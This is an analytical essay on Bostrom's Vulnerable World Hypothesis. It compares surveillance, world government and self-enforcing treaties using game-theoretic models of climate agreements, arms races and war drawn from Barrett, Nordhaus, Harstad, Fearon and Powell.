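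With a safe first strike (Type 2a), the danger comes from a few powerful actors, usually states. By the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each expect to retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because nobody thought a fleet of missile submarines could be destroyed in a single strike. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whichever side struck first would have survived fairly well, so fear alone could have led either side to attack.

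Sometimes many actors each have a reason to do a little harm (Type 2b). Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours, in which the temperature would rise by 15 or 20 degrees. He also imagines a private action that saves each person a small share of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He suspects a saving of less than 1 percent might tempt half of humanity.

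An invention may also carry a hidden risk (Type 0). Before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists at Los Alamos checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it would not. The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because American scientists had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. If the danger to the atmosphere had been real and scientists had missed it through a similar mistake, the 1945 test would have killed everyone.

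### Four responses

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals far more effectively and governing states. He rejects a halt to all invention as unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself. He favours slowing dangerous technologies, for instance by not working on cheaper ways to enrich uranium, and speeding up protective ones. But if destruction remains easier than protection, this only delays the danger.

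Changing motives would do little against easy mass destruction. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with a new weapon. Suppose there are 100,000 of them, and the number needed is equally likely to fall between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to 100,000. Cutting the group to 50,000 helps only if the number needed lies between 50,000 and 100,000, which has about a 6 percent chance. Motives matter more when a handful of states hold the weapons. Bostrom notes that the possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

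That leaves policing and governance, and he thinks a general ability to survive black balls requires both.

### Policing individuals

Protection against easy mass destruction begins with police work inside each country. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world output. A state can set up such a system at home without other states' agreement. But if another state cannot police its territory, or refuses to because it values privacy more, a plague released there could still kill people everywhere.

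A treaty could require every state to monitor dangerous work and let foreign inspectors check whether it did. As with smallpox eradication, the result would depend on the weakest contributor. States would have good reason to comply, because an attacker might strike at home. They also wouldn't gain power over other states by neglecting their policing, as they would by secretly keeping weapons while others disarmed. If a small state still refused, the others could cut off its trade or even invade, without forming a world government. They could hardly do that to a great power with nuclear weapons, so a central authority stronger than any state would have a real advantage in that case.

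A world government would not automatically make the police more reliable, though. Suppose that each of 195 countries has a 99.9 percent chance of stopping every attacker in a given year. The chance that they all succeed is 0.999 to the power of 195, or about 82 percent, so an attacker would get through somewhere roughly every five or six years. A world government with the same police watching the same people would do no better. If one attack can kill billions, either arrangement would need far better policing than any that exists now.

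### Controlling states

Better policing at home does not remove a state's reasons to strike first. Bostrom thinks it could make war more likely, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting their people. He says effective global governance would make the solution "trivial", because a global authority would order every state to dismantle its weapons and inspectors would make sure nobody rebuilt them. The authority might also keep some weapons to deter cheating.

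States could agree to the same ban and the same inspections by treaty. Whether that would be enough depends mostly on timing. If a state needs a year to rebuild its weapons and inspectors would notice within a month, the other states have eleven months to respond, but if it needs only a week, they find out too late. An authority with its own arsenal has the advantage that it could respond immediately. But states that fear one another would first have to hand their weapons over to it, and if they could manage that, they would already have solved much of the problem. The alternative is for one power to disarm the rest by force, which could start the war that the authority was meant to prevent.

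Bostrom's main evidence that states would fail is the Cold War, when decades of effort brought only limited disarmament although everyone accepted the danger. But the Cold War also provides a counterexample, because submarines made a first strike less attractive without a world government or even a treaty. So technology can also reduce this kind of danger, although nobody can count on that happening in time.

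Treaties have the best chance of preventing harm that comes from very many small actions. Bostrom points out that dangerous emissions build up slowly, so governments can punish polluters afterwards, and it does not matter if a few escape. If people do the damage to save 1 percent of their income, a reliable fine of 2 percent would stop most of them. But some states may free ride by not imposing the fine. A world government could compel them, but so could other states, with large enough trade penalties. Bostrom cites one success, the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and one disappointment, the slow response to global warming.

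Neither a treaty nor a world government would reliably prevent an accident from a hidden risk. By Bostrom's definition, such an accident results from bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate, so even well-coordinated actors would go ahead. A single decision-maker may still help when experts disagree. If ten laboratories each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging an experiment safe, and any of them can run it alone, the chance that at least one runs it is about 65 percent. But the laboratories could avoid most of this risk by agreeing to proceed only if a majority of them judge the experiment safe.

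Rivalry can turn the risk of an accident into a coordination problem. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to rule it out. They might have tested the bomb anyway because they feared Hitler would get one first. He suggests that a race to build superintelligent machines could put developers in the same position. In such cases, an agreement to wait would help if each side could check that the other was waiting.

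### Dangers nobody has foreseen

A treaty usually covers dangers its drafters have thought of, and the next black ball may not be one of them. Negotiations can take decades, while Bostrom thinks a dangerous technology could be used within hours or days of its discovery. He therefore wants the means of control to exist beforehand, even if governments do not use them fully. This is his best argument for a standing authority. Independent states could also prepare in advance by creating a joint inspectorate and agreeing that it may add new technologies to its list by majority vote. The arrangement would still fail if a great power rejected the vote and nobody could overrule it.

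Bostrom says that the authority would need power only over the gravest matters, such as wars between great powers and races to build weapons of mass destruction, and could leave everything else to the states. It might be hard to keep the authority within those limits, since one strong enough to stop great powers from fighting would be strong enough to take over much else. It is still an open question how little control would suffice. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that cites Bostrom's paper, asks how little intervention in other countries would be enough to keep the world stable.

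### Whether the world is vulnerable

No ordinary experiment could settle whether the hypothesis is true. Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that even if someone invented a cheap technology that wiped everyone out, that would not show the outcome had been nearly inevitable. He contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which such technologies are extremely unlikely to appear, and thinks many people assume the latter without arguing for it.

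Nielsen illustrates how a danger could stay hidden by describing a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium. Fires would almost never start there, so until its inhabitants learned chemistry, they would have no reason to suspect that a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the sands alight. Nielsen has not checked the details, and the example does not show that Earth has a similar hidden danger. But it is a good reason not to take much comfort from the lack of a black ball so far.

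Defensive technology may keep up with the threats. Tabarrok (2022), discussing his essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, argues that very good vaccines, protective equipment or improved immune systems could stop an engineered plague without mass surveillance. He says this depends on relative cost, so if infecting someone costs an attacker five dollars, a vaccine at one dollar a dose might be enough. One commenter replied that a technology is a black ball only if it devastates civilisation by default, so anything that vaccines could handle does not count. This definition protects Bostrom's claim from the objection, but leaves open whether any real germ would be a black ball.

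Another commenter's better reply was that a defence must be deployed as well as invented. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while a defence may have to work everywhere all the time. Nielsen points out that protection is also largely a public good, so markets tend to supply too little of it. He suggests taxing dangerous technologies. Separate states could each impose such a tax, though they might worry about losing business to states that did not.

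Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes that researchers map how possible technologies depend on one another, so that governments could steer away from the dangerous ones before anyone invents them. A good map would give states more time to negotiate, and lack of time is one of the main weaknesses of treaties. But attackers could also use the map to find dangerous technologies. Nielsen warns that knowing a dangerous technology is possible may be almost enough to bring it about. He recalls that a weapons designer once hinted in print at how simple a crude bomb could be, and a physicist who read the hints worked out a design.

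### The danger in the remedy

Surveillance strong enough to stop every attacker could also keep a tyrant in power. Bostrom accepts this and says his argument is only one consideration among several and may not settle the matter. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, he said one existential risk is a global surveillance tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. One safeguard he suggests is to require several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the system. Nielsen thinks better design could go further. He asks whether a system could suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as people have now, but does not say how to build one. Tabarrok doubts that any familiar kind of government would use such power well. He cites farm subsidies, which almost every country still pays even though economists have long known they are wasteful.

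Surveillance might even create some of the people it is supposed to catch. Ćirković's example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade the Earth years after Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. He suggests that totalitarian rule turns some of its victims, and some of its supporters, against humanity as a whole. If so, more surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual, which would seem to justify still more surveillance. His evidence is a novel and the history of totalitarian movements. He doesn't estimate how many people would turn against humanity in this way, though even a small number would matter if one person could kill billions.

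Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, fear that a powerful group could present its own interests as those of humanity and use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers. Ćirković thinks they have misunderstood Bostrom, because the measures Bostrom discusses are proportionate to the threat. That is a fair reading of Bostrom, but it does not answer the worry, because whoever runs the system would probably also judge how large the threat is. Independent powers could at least challenge one another's estimates.

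## Models of cooperation without an enforcer

An agreement between independent powers has to be self-enforcing, since no higher authority can make them keep it. Whether treaties could substitute for a world government depends largely on when self-enforcing agreements are possible, and game theorists have worked out fairly exact conditions for them.

### When it pays to keep a promise

In the arms race described earlier, two powers get 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if both arm. A power that arms alone gets 5 and its rival gets 0. If they choose only once, both arm. But suppose they face the same choice every year, with no known end, and each has a policy of holding back until the other arms, then arming every year after that.

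Whether a power gains by cheating then depends on how much it cares about later years. Let *d* be the weight it gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's, so that a payoff two years ahead has weight *d*², and so on. This weight reflects patience and the chance that the relationship will last. If a government values next year's payoff at 95 percent of this year's and sees a 10 percent chance that the relationship will end before then, *d* is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

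A power that keeps its promise gets 3 every year, which is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. A power that cheats gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year. Keeping the promise is at least as good if

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least 0.5. A government that cares about next year at least half as much as this year has no reason to cheat, even though nobody can force it to cooperate.

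A much more general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. It shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them more, on average, than it can guarantee itself. In the arms race, each power can guarantee itself 1 a year by always arming. Permanent restraint is one pattern the powers could sustain, but they could also get stuck arming nine years out of ten, which gives each an average of 1.2. Or B might hold back every year while A arms every other year. A would then average 4 and B only 1.5, but B would accept this because it would get 1 if the arrangement broke down. Arming every year is stable too, since neither side gains by holding back alone.

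The folk theorem shows that independent powers can cooperate, but not that they will. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, suggests that one purpose of international talks may be to settle on one of the better patterns of behavior.

The threat to arm for ever is also hard to believe, because both sides would gain by forgiving. A shorter punishment can work almost as well. If the powers return to restraint after three years of arming, the threat deters cheating as long as *d* is at least about 0.54. They might be tempted to skip that punishment too, but they can avoid the problem by making the cheater compensate its victim. The cheater holds back for a year while the victim arms, and then both return to restraint. The victim gets 5 in that year, so it has no reason to forgive early, and the punishment deters cheating if *d* is at least two-thirds. This might suit a trade dispute,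 but a state that fears attack would be less willing to spend a year disarmed beside an armed rival.

### When repetition is not enough

Cooperation breaks down if both sides know when their dealings will end. If they have ten years left, neither can lose future cooperation by arming in the tenth, so both will arm then. Since that will happen whatever they do in the ninth year, they have no future cooperation to lose by arming in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so both arm from the first.

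Poor verification also makes cheating more attractive. If cheating stays hidden for four years, the cheater gets 5 each year and the condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*⁴, so the weight on next year must be at least about 0.84. The government in the earlier example, with a weight of 0.86, would only just comply. Inspectors may also miss a violation altogether. If they have a chance *q* of catching a cheater in any year, *d* must be at least 1/(1 + *q*), which is 0.8 if that chance is one in four. Harstad finds the same effect in a model of climate treaties, where better monitoring lets countries promise deeper cuts.

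A more serious problem arises if cheating can end the game. Suppose that secretly arming has a probability *w* of giving the cheater permanent dominance, worth 5 a year for ever, and otherwise leads to the usual punishment. The condition for restraint is then

*d*(1 − *w*) ≥ 0.5

With *w* at 0.3, *d* must be at least 0.71. If *w* is one half or more, no government is patient enough, because a government that cares more about the future also places more value on a permanent win. Repetition works by letting the victim respond, which it can't do after a decisive win. This gives some formal support to Bostrom's worry about arms races and sudden technological leads, but only where a secret attempt has a good chance of being decisive.

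### Why countries stay out of treaties

Repetition at first looks even more promising with 190 countries than with two. Suppose each country can cut its emissions once a year. A cut costs the country that makes it 2.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. No country would cut alone, because it would lose 1.5. If every country cuts, each gains 190 − 2.5 = 187.5. A country that stopped cutting would save 1.5 this year, but if all the others then stopped for ever, it would lose 187.5 in every later year. That threat would deter a government even if it gave next year only 1% as much weight as this one.

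But the others would be foolish to carry out the threat, because each of the 189 gets 186.5 a year if they continue without the cheater and nothing if they stop. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) compares this kind of punishment to a doomsday device, since it also hurts those who use it. The real difficulty is therefore to stop countries from staying out while the others continue. Barrett (1998) writes that "the constraint on international cooperation is free-rider deterrence, not compliance enforcement."

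Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) found that such treaties can achieve little when many countries share a resource. A simple linear version of the model shows why. Each country decides whether to join, and then the members decide together whether to cut. They cut only if their combined cuts are worth more to each member than the 2.5 its own cut costs.

| Countries in the treaty | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
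|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (they do not cut) | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 190 | 187.5 | 189 |

In a treaty of three, each member gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. If one left, the other two would stop cutting, because each would get only 2 from cuts that cost it 2.5. The country that left would then get nothing, so nobody leaves. In a treaty of four, a member gets 1.5 by staying and 3 by leaving, because the other three would carry on without it, so it leaves. The same is true of every larger treaty.

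The stable treaty therefore has three members. They get 0.5 each and the 187 outsiders get 3 each, for a total of 562.5. If all 190 cooperated, they would get 187.5 each, or 35,625 in total, so the treaty achieves less than 2 percent of the possible total.

A higher cost would produce a larger treaty but leave much less to gain from cooperating. If each cut cost 149.5, the stable treaty would have 150 members, the fewest that would make cutting worthwhile. It would yield 6,075 in total, against 7,695 for full cooperation. *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1999) found that the number of countries that is too many depends on the problem, since three can be too many for some problems while 200 is a small number for others.

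The limit can be stricter if countries also choose how deeply to cut. In Harstad's version, where each further cut costs more than the last, a treaty has at most three members, however large the costs and benefits are. A larger treaty calls for deeper cuts, so each member saves more by leaving.

Real treaties often have far more members. One explanation is that they require little. Harstad shows that if members give one another's benefits only a fraction *w* of the full weight when they set their cuts, up to 1 + 2/*w* countries will join. With *w* at one-tenth, the treaty has 21 members, each of which cuts as much as a member of the three-country treaty would. Together they cut seven times as much, and every member is better off, but these cuts are still only a tenth of what would be best for the 21. By the same formula, a treaty that all 190 countries were willing to join would achieve about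 1 percent of the extra cuts that would be best for them all, so a large membership is weak evidence of cooperation.

### What could keep more countries in

*Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* describes three approaches treaties take. Many appeal to states to put the common interest first, some get their members to punish free riders, and a few coordinate what states do. These appeals do not change the numbers in the table, but several other measures would.

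One option is a trade penalty on countries outside the treaty. A country saves 1.5 by leaving the full treaty, so a penalty of 2 would keep all 190 in. If it works, no country ever incurs it. Reaching full membership is difficult, however, because a handful of countries can't do much damage by restricting trade. Suppose an outsider loses 0.01 for each country in the treaty. Joining is then worthwhile only once the treaty has more than 150 members. Below that number the treaty shrinks back to three, and above it everyone joins. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) likewise concludes that linking trade to a public good produces, at best, a coordination game. As in the stag hunt, countries need to be confident that enough others will take part.

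A treaty can also include a minimum-participation clause, under which it takes effect only when a certain number of countries have ratified it. If the number is 150 and exactly 150 ratify, the treaty fails if any one of them leaves. Each gets 147.5 with the treaty and nothing without it, so each stays. The other 40 countries free-ride, but the total is still 28,125, or 79 percent of the maximum. A clause requiring all 190 would in theory do better. But if one country refused, the other 189 could each gain 186.5 by dropping the clause and going ahead, so a country that expects them to do this can safely refuse.

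Sometimes a natural threshold has the same effect as such a clause. Suppose that a disaster will cost every country 100 unless at least 150 countries cut. If 149 others are cutting, the last one pays a net 1.5 to avoid losing 100, so the arrangement holds without any penalty. Countries would still have to settle which 40 need not act, and an outcome in which nobody acts is also stable. Nordhaus adds that such an arrangement might survive one country leaving but not several countries joining and leaving at once.

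The threshold must also be fairly well known. If it is equally likely to be any number of countries from 1 to 190, one more cut reduces a country's expected loss from the disaster by only 100/190, or about 0.53. The cut costs 1.5, so cooperation collapses. If scientists could narrow the range to 40 possible numbers, a cut within that range would reduce the expected loss by 2.5, and countries would again have a reason to act even without an enforcer.

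In theory, side payments are very powerful in the example. A payment of 1.6 would persuade any country to cut. If two countries split that cost, each would pay 0.8 for a cut worth 1 to it, so they could profitably pay the other 188 countries to cut. Neither payer could safely withdraw, because the other would not pay 1.6 alone. But the payers would end up with 37.6 each, while each country they paid would have 187.1. Every country would therefore rather receive the money than provide it, so countries would have an incentive to free ride on the payments instead of on the cuts.

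Payments make more sense when countries differ, because some have more to gain than others. Harstad cites work by Barrett showing that very unequal countries may need payments to form a large treaty, but also work by Hoel and Schneider in which payments lead to more emissions. Nordhaus worries that bargaining over money may never settle. If three regions divide a gain of 300 by majority vote, two of them can replace an equal split with 110 each for themselves and 80 for the third. The third can then offer one of the others 120 to change sides, and so on.

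### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus worked out in more detail how trade penalties might overcome free riding on climate change. Members of his proposed club agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He prefers this to a tariff based on the carbon content of goods, because many emissions come from producing things that are not traded. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so a carbon tariff would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

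The club relies on countries' access to one another's markets, which they value for other reasons. It also gives members a reason to carry out the punishment. Many sanctions hurt the countries that impose them, but trade studies suggest that a small tariff can make an importing country slightly better off at its suppliers' expense.

Nordhaus illustrates the effect with the choice the United States would face if all other high-income countries had joined a $25 club. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

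| Tariff on outsiders | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4 percent | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Much of the gain from joining comes from tariffs on imports from the countries still outside, which bring in $36.7 billion. That income would disappear if everyone joined. But Nordhaus also estimates that if the United States were the only outsider, a 2 percent tariff would cost it $10 billion a year, more than the $8.2 billion it would save by staying out.

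He then simulated the choices of 15 regions under four carbon prices and 11 tariff rates. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. A coalition of the countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, also fell apart without penalties. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a 3 percent tariff was enough to capture all the potential gains from cooperation. At $50, a 5 percent tariff captured over 90 percent of them. At $100, the club achieved very little except at the highest tariffs.

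The club fails at high carbon prices because cutting emissions becomes much more expensive, while the harm from a tariff stays the same. It is therefore least able to attract members when climate change is most harmful. For example, a large country that bears a tenth of the world's climate damage would, out of self-interest, set a carbon price of $2.50 per ton when the global damage is $25 per ton, and $10 when it is $100. To join the club, it would have to raise its price by $22.50 in the first case and $90 in the second.

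Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, because countries would first amend trade law to forbid it. This leaves open who would enforce the amended law against a large trading power. He warns that the club could endanger the open trading system, and calls his results an extended example rather than a specific proposal. Still, the results are a good counterexample to the idea that only a central authority can change the payoffs enough to secure cooperation. They apply much less to weapons, because a state that expected a new weapon to decide whether it survived would be very unlikely to give it up to avoid a 10 percent tariff.

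### One dominant power

The size of countries matters as well as their number. In a simple version of Nordhaus's model, each country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output times the global damage per ton. The average price, as a fraction of the ideal one, is the sum of the squares of these shares. Ten equal countries would reach 10 percent of the ideal price, and countries with their actual sizes would reach about 12 percent. Two equal powers would reach 50 percent, and a single state covering the world would reach 100 percent. The shortfall shrinks steadily as power becomes more concentrated, which fits Bostrom's cautious wording about "a large number" of independent agencies.

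A dominant state might therefore supply global public goods without ruling the world. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the Depression of the 1930s was so deep and long partly because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. Political scientists developed this into the theory of hegemonic stability, the idea that an open and orderly world economy depends on one leading power, or hegemon. Armstrong and Quah (2023), in *Economics for the Global Economic Order*, explain that great powers take on tasks such as making and enforcing international rules or lending in a crisis because these are much too expensive for small states. But great powers do only as much of this as suits them, which is less than would be best for the world.

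The political scientist Robert Keohane replied to the theory in *After Hegemony* (1984). He accepted that American dominance had helped create the postwar economic institutions, but argued that cooperation could continue as that dominance faded, because institutions are easier to maintain than to build. Institutions make new agreements easier to negotiate. In terms of the repeated game, they make cheating easier to detect by giving governments information about who is complying. They also give governments more to lose from cheating, because governments meet in them repeatedly and breaking one promise can damage a country's reputation on other matters.

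Keohane's argument weakens the case for a permanent ruler, but he does not explain how the institutions would have begun without a dominant state. He also wrote mainly about economic relations among rich market democracies, which already shared many interests. Rivals that fear attack share fewer interests and have more reason to hide what they are doing.

### Altruism, foresight and many small treaties

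The participation models assume that governments care only about their own countries. In the linear example, a very small amount of concern for others would lead a government to act without a treaty. If it valued a benefit to each other country at 1 percent of the same benefit at home, its cut would be worth 1 + 189 × 0.01 = 2.89 to it, which is more than the cost of 2.5. But Harstad reports work by Schopf in which altruism has mixed effects. It makes countries more willing to join a treaty, but if it affects how deeply the members cut, outsiders take advantage of them and the treaty can shrink.

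The models may also make governments too short-sighted, since a country could consider that leaving a treaty might set off further departures. In the version where countries choose how deeply to cut, a treaty of three is stable but a treaty of four is not, because one member can leave and the other three will stay. A far-sighted member of a five-country treaty would stay, because its departure would leave an unstable treaty of four, which would then shrink to three. Harstad gives the next stable sizes as eight and 13, provided that countries can leave but not rejoin.

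Countries can also deter free riding by making a treaty's length depend on who joins. In a model that Harstad developed with Marco Battaglini, members sign a long treaty if every expected country has joined and a short one otherwise. Under a short treaty, countries invest too little in clean technology, because a country that has already invested gets a worse deal at the next negotiation. Staying out therefore leads to a short treaty, which is bad for every country, including the one that stayed out. If investment costs rise as steeply as the costs of using less energy, and *d* is 0.9, the formula allows a treaty of 21 countries instead of three.

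The linear example depends most on the assumption that there can be only one treaty. Three outsiders can always gain 0.5 each by forming another, whatever everyone else is doing. If countries keep doing this, 189 of them end up in 63 separate three-country treaties. Each treaty is stable because, as before, if one member leaves, the other two stop cutting. The total payoff is 35,437.5, more than 99 percent of what full cooperation would yield.

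The result is less impressive when countries choose how much to cut emissions, because the members of a small treaty consider only the benefits to their own group. In Nordhaus's version, ten identical countries form five pairs and reach only a fifth of the ideal carbon price. *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*, a VoxEU column, reports that dividing all the members of the United Nations into smaller groups does not help, but that two or three competing treaties among the largest emitters would still reduce emissions.

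Having several coalitions instead of one may also help countries learn that cooperating benefits them. *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* (Vasconcelos, Hannam and colleagues, 2019) models players who don't know the rules of the game and copy whatever behaviour has the best results on average. In a single coalition, contributors and free riders share the same benefits, but only contributors give anything up, so free riding always looks better and cooperation collapses. With many overlapping coalitions, players can see that groups with more contributors produce more, and cooperation lasts much better even though nobody punishes free riders. The model assumes that a player behaves the same way in every coalition it joins, so it doesn't cover a state that honours its trade agreements while breaking an arms treaty.

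### What this means for "only"

None of these models gives a general reason why independent powers must fail. In the linear example, they fail when they can sign only one treaty and cannot penalise outsiders, but either several treaties or a modest penalty can remove most of the loss. Success is not guaranteed either, because most of the remedies leave the bad outcome stable too, and countries still need some way to reach the good one.

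Bostrom's claim has more support where a secret violation could bring permanent victory. Even then, a central authority would help only if it detected the violation sooner than the other states would have. Otherwise the violator could defeat the authority too.

Someone would also have to create the authority. Suppose the 190 countries in the example considered founding a world government that could make its members cut emissions. Each would get 187.5 if all joined, but any one country would get 189 by staying out while the others joined. Founding the government by consent would thus face the same free riding as the treaty, and the founders would need the same penalties or participation clauses to overcome it.

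## Models of war, arms races and binding commitments

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that war needs a fuller explanation than the common one, which is that states fight when they expect to gain by it because no ruler above them stops them. War destroys lives and wealth on both sides, so two governments that can foresee roughly how it would end could agree on a similar result beforehand and avoid the losses. The lack of a ruler can explain a war between rational governments only if it stops them from reaching such a deal or from trusting each other to keep it. The cases where it does this are the strongest formal argument for an enforcer.

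### Why a deal should beat war

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them. State A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Any division that gives A more than 0.5 and less than 0.7 leaves both better off than fighting.

The range of acceptable deals is as wide as the two costs added together. If each side's cost rose to 0.3, any share for A between 0.3 and 0.9 would be better for both sides than war. More destructive weapons therefore widen this range, as long as both sides would suffer from them.

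This result rests on three assumptions. Both sides must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they don't know what it is. Neither side can prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a guaranteed share of the same average value. And they must be able to divide the territory, or to make up for an uneven division with money or concessions elsewhere. Fearon considers three reasons why rational governments might still fight: they keep secrets, they cannot divide the stakes, or they cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

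### Secrets, bluffs and thrones

In the example, A may not know what war would cost B. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B's cost is 0.3 and a 40 percent chance that it is 0.1. If A demands just under 0.7 of the territory, B accepts in either case. If A demands just under 0.9, B accepts only if its cost is 0.3. The larger demand is worth about 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 to A, compared with about 0.7 for the smaller one, so A makes the larger demand and runs a 40 percent risk of war.

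B could announce its true cost of fighting, but A would have no reason to believe it, because B would claim a low cost either way to get a better deal. To convince A, B has to do something it would not dare to do if it were bluffing, such as mobilising its army, which can bring the war closer.

On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military action against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but it had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed Japan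 if it had simply claimed to be stronger than they thought, and explaining its plan of attack might have ruined the plan.

A ruler would not eliminate secrets. Fearon points out that the same reasoning explains why some lawsuits go to trial, even though the parties have a court above them and would both save money by settling. The court does make failing to agree much less harmful, and independent states might get some of the same benefit from better inspection.

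Indivisible stakes are a weaker explanation. The dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which only one could hold. But states can usually offer something else in return, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently have to share out construction contracts. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that a lottery is always better for both sides than war. If A would win a war with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, a lottery with the same odds gives each the same chance of the throne and avoids the losses of fighting. But the loser may refuse to accept the result, so the underlying problem is trust rather than indivisibility.

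### Promises that nobody can trust

Some deals fail even when neither side has any secrets. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight face to face, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a promise of peace. Repeated dealings don't help either, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

States face this problem if striking first brings a large enough advantage. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first but only 0.45 if B did, and each side still loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the territory by fighting. A needs at least 0.65 of the territory to refrain from attacking, and B needs at least 0.45. These shares add to 1.1, so no division can satisfy both. In general, no peaceful division will hold by itself if the gap between A's two chances of winning, here 0.3, is larger than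 the two sides' combined loss from fighting, here 0.2.

Fearon doubts that this extreme case has caused many wars. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but until that July they had lived in peace with the same weapons. He thinks wars more often begin because a declining power wants to fight before its position gets worse. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started this way. Powell shows that a sudden shift of power causes the trouble in both cases, because a state that does not attack gives its rival the advantage of striking first.

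Suppose a declining power and a rising power dispute a territory worth 1 in each of two years. The declining power would win a war now with probability 0.7, but next year with probability only 0.2. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whenever the war happens, and the winner keeps the territory from then on. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to the declining power and 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the rising one. Both would do better if the declining power took 0.7 of the territory in each year, which would give it 1.4 and its rival 0.6.

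Next year, the rising power will have no reason to keep that promise. A war then would be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the declining power, which would have to accept any share above that. Even if the rising power gives up the whole territory this year, the declining power can expect only 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, which is less than the 1.3 it can expect from fighting now. So it attacks now to avoid the settlement it would have to accept next year, even if it does not fear a later attack by its rival.

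That calculation assumes, as Fearon's model does, that the rising power will set the terms next year. Powell asks a stricter question, which is how much the rising power could credibly promise whoever set the terms. Next year it could secure 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting, so nobody would believe a promise to take less. That leaves at most 0.3 for the declining power, for a total of 1.3, exactly what it can get from war. The outcome therefore depends on how far the declining power expects to fall:

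| Declining power's chance of winning next year | Most it can get by waiting if its rival sets the terms | Most it can get by waiting on any credible terms | Result when war now is worth 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | Peace |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | Depends on who sets the terms |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | War if the rival sets the terms, otherwise at best a tie |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | War |

Powell's general rule is that war follows if what the rising power can secure by fighting grows by more than the two sides would save by staying at peace. In the bottom row, the rising power can secure 0.5 by fighting now and 0.8 by fighting next year. This increase of 0.3 is more than the 0.2 the two sides would save.

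Whether a shift in power leads to war depends on how much the war would destroy and for how long. In a version of his model with no final year, Powell assumes that war permanently destroys a fixed fraction of what the territory yields. If that fraction is 10 percent, very patient states fight when the chance of victory is about to shift by more than 11 percentage points. If it is half, no shift is large enough to make them fight. But in Fearon's version, states bear the losses from war only once, so almost any lasting shift can justify war to a patient enough government. The case for an enforcer is therefore weakest when war would permanently ruin both sides and strongest when an attacker expects to escape most of the damage, as in Bostrom's example of a safe first strike.

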